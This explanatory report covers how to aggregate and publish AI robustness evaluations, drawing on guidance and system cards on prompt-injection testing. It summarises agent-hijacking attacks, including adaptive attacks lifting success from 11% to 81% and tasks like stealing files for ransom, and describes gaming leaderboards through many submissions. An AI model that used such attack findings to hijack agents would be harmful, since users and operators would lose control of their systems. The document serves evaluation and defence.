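A buyer has to pick one model, and a profile of separate scores often leaves several candidates. The buyer then has to make the hardest judgement, which is how much each family of attacks matters. This is a problem for buyers who know less about attackers than the evaluator does, such as a hospital manager choosing a chatbot. A bank with its own security team can make that judgement better than the evaluator can, because it knows which attacks it faces and the evaluator doesn't.

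Readers may also average the columns by eye, which gives every family equal weight even though nobody chose that weighting. This seems hard to prevent in a table with nine columns. Pass marks help a little, because readers then look for failures instead of forming a general impression.

Developers will quote their best column. In the running example, A comes first on F1, B on F2 and C on F3, so all three could truthfully advertise a first place. Developers could also choose weights that favour their own system. *Rank-optimal weighting* (2016) finds the weights that give each country its highest possible rank in the OECD Better Life Index, which lets users set their own weights. It suggests that a university could use the method to find the priorities under which it outperforms most others. Publishing the full profile lets a buyer or journalist look up the columns that a developer left out,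 although it doesn't stop selective quotation.

A profile, like any summary of the same tests, covers only the families of attacks that the evaluator tested. But its column headings show which families those were, so a reader who finds no column for multi-turn attacks can ask about them.

A less obvious drawback arises when developers submit many versions to the same benchmark. They learn something about the test inputs from each result and can use it to raise their score without improving the model. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that detailed feedback makes this easier. If a leaderboard announces only new record averages, developers learn little, because most submissions set no record. With several criteria, many more submissions are the best under some weighting of those criteria, and developers learn more about the hidden inputs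 from each announcement.

With a fixed number of criteria, the number of test inputs needed to track the best scores reliably grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. But if the number of criteria grows in proportion to that logarithm, the number of inputs needed can grow much faster, with the square root of the number of submissions.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks. They made thousands of systems that sent each prompt to one of two existing models at random, then combined the more successful ones by majority vote. A "false winner" was a system that came first on the reused test inputs but not on fresh ones. The attack produced a false winner in 95% of trials on average when the benchmark revealed the profile of every system that no earlier one dominated, and in 49% when it revealed only new record averages.

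These were deliberate attacks with up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem. Announcing only clear improvements reduced the number of false winners, but could also hold back real progress. The problem poses little risk to a buyer who tests three finished models once. The risk is greatest for a public leaderboard that returns a full profile for every submission and keeps the same test inputs for years.

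## What a robustness report should contain

An evaluator can publish both a profile and a summary. To interpret either, readers need to know how the evaluator attacked the models and what counted as a success. Existing guidance covers most of these details but includes little on how to combine results from different attack families.

### Existing guidance

Carlini and colleagues give the most specific advice on combining attacks in their 2019 guide to testing image classifiers. They recommend reporting the per-input worst case, which they call strictly more useful than a separate result for each attack. They object to conclusions such as "A is more robust against attack X and B against attack Y", especially when one of the attacks is weak. But their rule applies only within one threat model. They say it is not meaningful to compare a defence against small changes to every pixel with one against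 changes to a few pixels. Their objection to separate scores is therefore much weaker for families as different as rotations and pixel changes.

They also ask for a curve of accuracy against attack strength and a short table of varied, well-tuned attacks instead of a long table of similar ones. They warn that a defence could satisfy their whole checklist and still be useless.

Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations for comparing attack success rates: define what the rate measures, compare rates only when they estimate the same quantity, check that complying with each test request would really be harmful, and report the judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack method. None covers averaging across families of attacks. In reviewing published jailbreak studies, they found that the success rate was often defined ambiguously and that the released code often omitted its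 calculation.

In the United States, guidance comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, deals with prompt injections that make an AI agent carry out an attacker's task. CAISI tested an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in simulated workplaces, and the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on some of the user tasks and tried them on the others, where the best attack succeeded 81% of the time.

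CAISI also broke down an average success rate of 57% across five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files and demanding a ransom. Running a malicious script was both serious and easy. Stealing the files succeeded much less often, but CAISI says developers should still take it seriously because of the harm. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the mean rose only to 80%, so some combinations of task and attack must have failed nearly every time.

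In January 2026 CAISI released NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks, for public comment. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes its guidance as voluntary. As quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft treats worst-case measurement as an emerging practice for high-stakes decisions and advises evaluators to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". It presents the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want repeated trials to be a basic requirement, because developers can fix a system that always fails on the same tasks more easily than one that fails on different tasks each time. They also want reports to show how severe the failures were.

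| Guidance | Averages | Worst cases | Repeated attempts | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Prefer the per-input result | Count an input as broken if any attack succeeds | Lengthen the search until success stops rising | Short table of varied attacks |
| Chouldechova and colleagues | No rule for families | No rule for families | Define how attempts combine | Judge accuracy by model and attack method |
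| CAISI on hijacking | Useful alongside results by task | Weigh the harm of each task | Test several where attackers can repeat | By malicious task |
| NIST AI 800-2 draft | Give item-level results too | Emerging practice for high stakes | Balance cost against uncertainty | By test item |

International guidance goes no further on this point. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on automated evaluations from an international network of government institutes, excludes red teaming and the interpretation of results.

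NIST has proposed CoRIx, a general structure for aggregating measurements of how well AI systems keep working in varied real-world settings. NIST's *ARIA Participation and CoRIx* describes it as a tree with a summary at each node, and GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* says evaluators can zoom in on parts of it. In the running example, the tree would have a model's overall score at the top, its three family scores below and its 100 inputs at the bottom. This would keep the details available, but someone would still have to choose between an average and a minimum at each node.

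### What developers publish

Developers usually release a system card, a report on their own tests, with each new model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) covers prompt injection in separate parts for external red teaming, coding, computer use and browser use. Anthropic has since released version 5.2. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviews the new card, which again has a section on prompt injection in agents.

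Separate results matter because models can rank differently on them. Anthropic reports in its June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark, but it scored between two earlier models on coding and computer-use safety tests.

Anthropic also accounts for repeated attempts. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the attack success rate within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. In a separate test of browser agents, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the rule of three would give a 95% upper limit of about 2.3% on the share of similar scenarios in which an attack succeeds. That limit would apply only to the attacks tested, so "solved" is too strong.

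At least some of the attackers in the Fable 5 card's evaluations were adaptive. Digital Applied (2026) quotes the card's success rate for adaptive attacks on coding agents as 0.41%, with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8.

VentureBeat compared the cards for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3. OpenAI gave GPT-5.2's scores on prompt injection benchmarks, but did not separate them by type of agent or show how they changed with repeated attempts. A reader could average the scores, but couldn't estimate the risk from a persistent attacker. Human testers, who can adapt as they work, had spent more than 5,000 hours attacking the earlier GPT-5, but a reader can't tell from the hours how often the attacks succeeded.

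For Gemini 3, Google reported improvements relative to earlier models but not absolute attack success rates by type of agent. A halved success rate could mean a fall from 80% to 40% or from 2% to 1%, so readers can't calculate an average or a worst case from relative improvements alone. OpenAI and Google have both released newer models since this comparison, and their reporting may have changed.

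Readers can do more with Anthropic's separate rates. For example, a company that uses only coding agents can ignore the browser results. But readers shouldn't average a rate for 15 attempts with a rate for 200, and they can't calculate a per-input worst case across coding and browsing because the two tests use different scenarios.

### What to report

A useful report needs nine items:

1. **Threat model and system tested.** The report should state what the attacker wants, knows and may do, and which version and safeguards the evaluator tested. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so a score for one may not apply to the other. Anthropic states in each section of the card which one it tested.

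2. **Success rule.** Readers need the definition of success and the judge's error rates for each model and family. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for a harmful one. The mistake was rare with other models, so a single overall error rate would have hidden it.

3. **Attempts.** The report should give the number of attempts, how the evaluator combined them, and preferably the success rate at several numbers of attempts. The 0.41% for Fable 5 shows why. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of 200 attempts succeeded, attackers broke very few scenarios. If it is the share of all attempts, there were 0.82 successes per scenario on average, and attackers could have broken anywhere from 0.41% to 82% of the scenarios.

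4. **Strength and cost of each family.** A low score can mean a weak model or a strong attack. The limits on the attack, the computing used, the hours of human work and the price per attempt help readers tell which.

5. **Profile with intervals.** The report should give a score for each family and explain what its interval covers. In its statistical guidance of February 2026, NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of items. Model A's 90 under F1 is exact for the 100 inputs if A always responds in the same way. As an estimate for all similar inputs, it has a 95% interval of about 83 to 94.

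6. **Results for each input.** These allow readers to calculate the per-input worst case for any set of families. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the existing records were not detailed enough.

7. **Adaptation.** The report should say what the attackers knew about the defence, how long they worked, and whether they developed attacks on the same inputs that they used for the final score. CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% shows how little a score on existing attacks may reveal.

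8. **Weights.** Any average needs its weights and the evidence for them. If the evaluator weighted the families equally for lack of evidence, the report should say so.

9. **Date of the attack list.** A new attack can lower a worst-case score without any change in the model. Anthropic based its finding that Claude Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6 partly on a new benchmark. A comparison like this is fair only if the evaluator tests both models on the same version of the benchmark.

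The fourth and eighth items matter most for averages, and the sixth and seventh for worst cases. An evaluator who can't provide all nine can still publish useful results by making narrower claims. For instance, an evaluator without evidence for the weights can report how many of the tests a model passed, but should not present that count as a forecast.

### Matching the summary to the purpose

No single summary suits every decision. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft, takes a similar view of evaluation in general and describes how organisations can build tests around their own objectives. For robustness, four common purposes call for different summaries:

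| Purpose | Main summary | Evidence needed | Result in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast losses from known traffic | Average weighted by frequency and harm | Attack logs, including failures, and the cost of each kind of failure | A, if the families are equally common and harmful |
| Decide whether to release a high-risk system | Per-input worst case under adaptive attack, with the attackers' effort | Skilled testers and a pass mark set in advance | With a pass mark of 40, A and B fail and C passes for now |
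| Choose a product | Profile, with a pass mark for each relevant family | The attacks the buyer expects and its other protections | A, if the buyer's software blocks F2 |
| Track progress | Scores on a fixed list, by family, with new attacks as a separate series | Unchanged inputs, attacks and judge | Compare each model with its own earlier versions |

For the first purpose, the expected loss per 100 attacks is

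- sum over families of (share of attacks × number of failures per 100 × cost of one failure)

As before, a failure costs $10 under F1 or F3 and $1 under F2. If 60% of attacks use F2 and the rest are split equally between F1 and F3, the expected losses are $128 for A, $207 for B and $206 for C. A is therefore the best choice, although an average that left out harm would have favoured B, which survives more attacks than A once F2 makes up more than 42% of them.

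A release decision may not need a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red teaming can serve as an existence proof. If testers find a reliable way to get serious help with a weapon, that may be enough to delay release, whatever the average. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard works roughly this way.

Failing a model after any successful attack would be too strict to be useful. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, but far more often against some than others. A release standard therefore has to specify how reliably an attack must work and how much harm it must allow before the model fails, and how much effort the testers may spend.

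If several models pass on every family that matters to a buyer, the buyer can choose between them on price or ordinary performance.

To track progress, an evaluator can keep the old list of attacks and report scores on new attacks in a separate, dated series. If scores rise on the old attacks but not on the new ones, developers may have fixed only the familiar weaknesses.

### A specimen report

This specimen covers the running example in under 150 words. The versions, dates and testing arrangements are invented, like the scores.

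| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Systems | Models A, B and C, November 2026 versions, with no added filters |
| Attacker | Sees only the model's replies; wants any failure; one attempt per family on each input |
| Success rule | Incorrect behaviour, confirmed by two people |
| Inputs withstood out of 100 (F1, F2, F3) | A: 90, 20, 70. B: 65, 55, 45. C: 40, 40, 75 |
| Inputs that withstood all three | A: 12. B: 15. C: 40 |
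| Uncertainty | 95% margins of up to 10 points |
| Price per attempt | F1 $4, F2 $40, F3 $9 |
| Adaptation | None: testers chose the attacks before seeing the models |
| Average | Omitted, because the frequency of each family is unknown |
| Attack list | 1 November 2026 |
| Limits | Tailored or untested attacks may do more damage |
| Data | Separate file with the result for every input |

Readers can calculate the average, the worst-family score and the cost of a success from the specimen, though it doesn't name a best model. A buyer whose software blocks F2 could also use the separate file to look up exactly how many of A's inputs withstand both F1 and F3. The printed scores show only that this number is between 60 and 70.

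Because the testers tailored no attacks to these models, the specimen is poor evidence that C is safe enough for a high-risk use.

### What publication gives attackers

Attackers can also use a profile to find where each model is weak. An attacker who picks a family at random breaks 40 of A's 100 inputs on average, but after reading the profile would use F2 and break 80. The gain is smaller for the other models, from 45 to 55 for B and from about 48 to 60 for C. Publishing a profile therefore helps attackers most when a model has one severe weakness, which is also when buyers most need to know about it.

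Keeping the profile secret protects less if attackers can experiment. They would need only a few attempts with each family to learn that F2 works best against A. Secrecy mainly hinders people who lack the resources to experiment or who risk a ban if they do.

Publishing the text of a successful attack is more dangerous than publishing a score, because others can copy the attack and it may work on other models. In the contest that CAISI describes, attacks that had beaten more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but the reverse was not true. A developer who publishes a successful attack on a more robust model may therefore put users of less robust models at risk, even after fixing its own.

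Evaluators can publish per-input results without releasing the inputs or the attacks. For the running example, each model would have a table with 100 numbered rows and three columns of ones and zeros. Readers could calculate every summary in this report from these tables. They would still need to know what kind of attack each column represents, which MLCommons withheld.

Readers can't tell from numbered rows whether the test requests were harmful or whether the judge was right. An independent auditor could inspect the full records and publish a verdict on both. For each family, the evaluator could also release example attacks that no longer work, or describe a weakness in detail only after developers have fixed it.

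Keeping the inputs secret also makes it harder for developers to train on them. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports on a US programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. But developers who submit many versions can learn something about hidden inputs even from a table of ones and zeros, so a public leaderboard needs to replace its inputs from time to time.

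### What testing costs

Complete results are expensive. In the running example, one attempt with every family on all 100 inputs costs 100 × ($4 + $40 + $9) = $5,300 for each model. An evaluator who wants only the per-input worst case can save money with RobustBench's method, starting with the cheapest family. For B, this means F1 on all 100 inputs, F3 on the 65 that remain and F2 on the last 25:

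- $4 × 100 + $9 × 65 + $40 × 25 = $1,985

This reduces the work by more than 60%, but it doesn't give complete scores for F2 and F3. The evaluator could estimate those by also testing random samples of the skipped inputs, but the intervals would be wider.

Adaptive testing needs skilled people as well as computing. At the $100 an hour used earlier, the 5,000 hours that testers spent on GPT-5 would have cost at least $500,000. Small developers and academic groups can't pay that much, so requiring it of everyone would favour the largest companies. A regulator could instead base the required effort on the possible harm, and ask for a narrower claim when testing was limited.

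With a small budget, a few different attacks that testers have adapted to the model are usually more useful than many standard ones, which follows the advice of Carlini and colleagues on short tables. They also recommend releasing the code and the trained model, which saves later testers time. When researchers re-examined a group of published defences in 2018, rebuilding them took five times as long as testing their security. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that one paper re-evaluated existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones.
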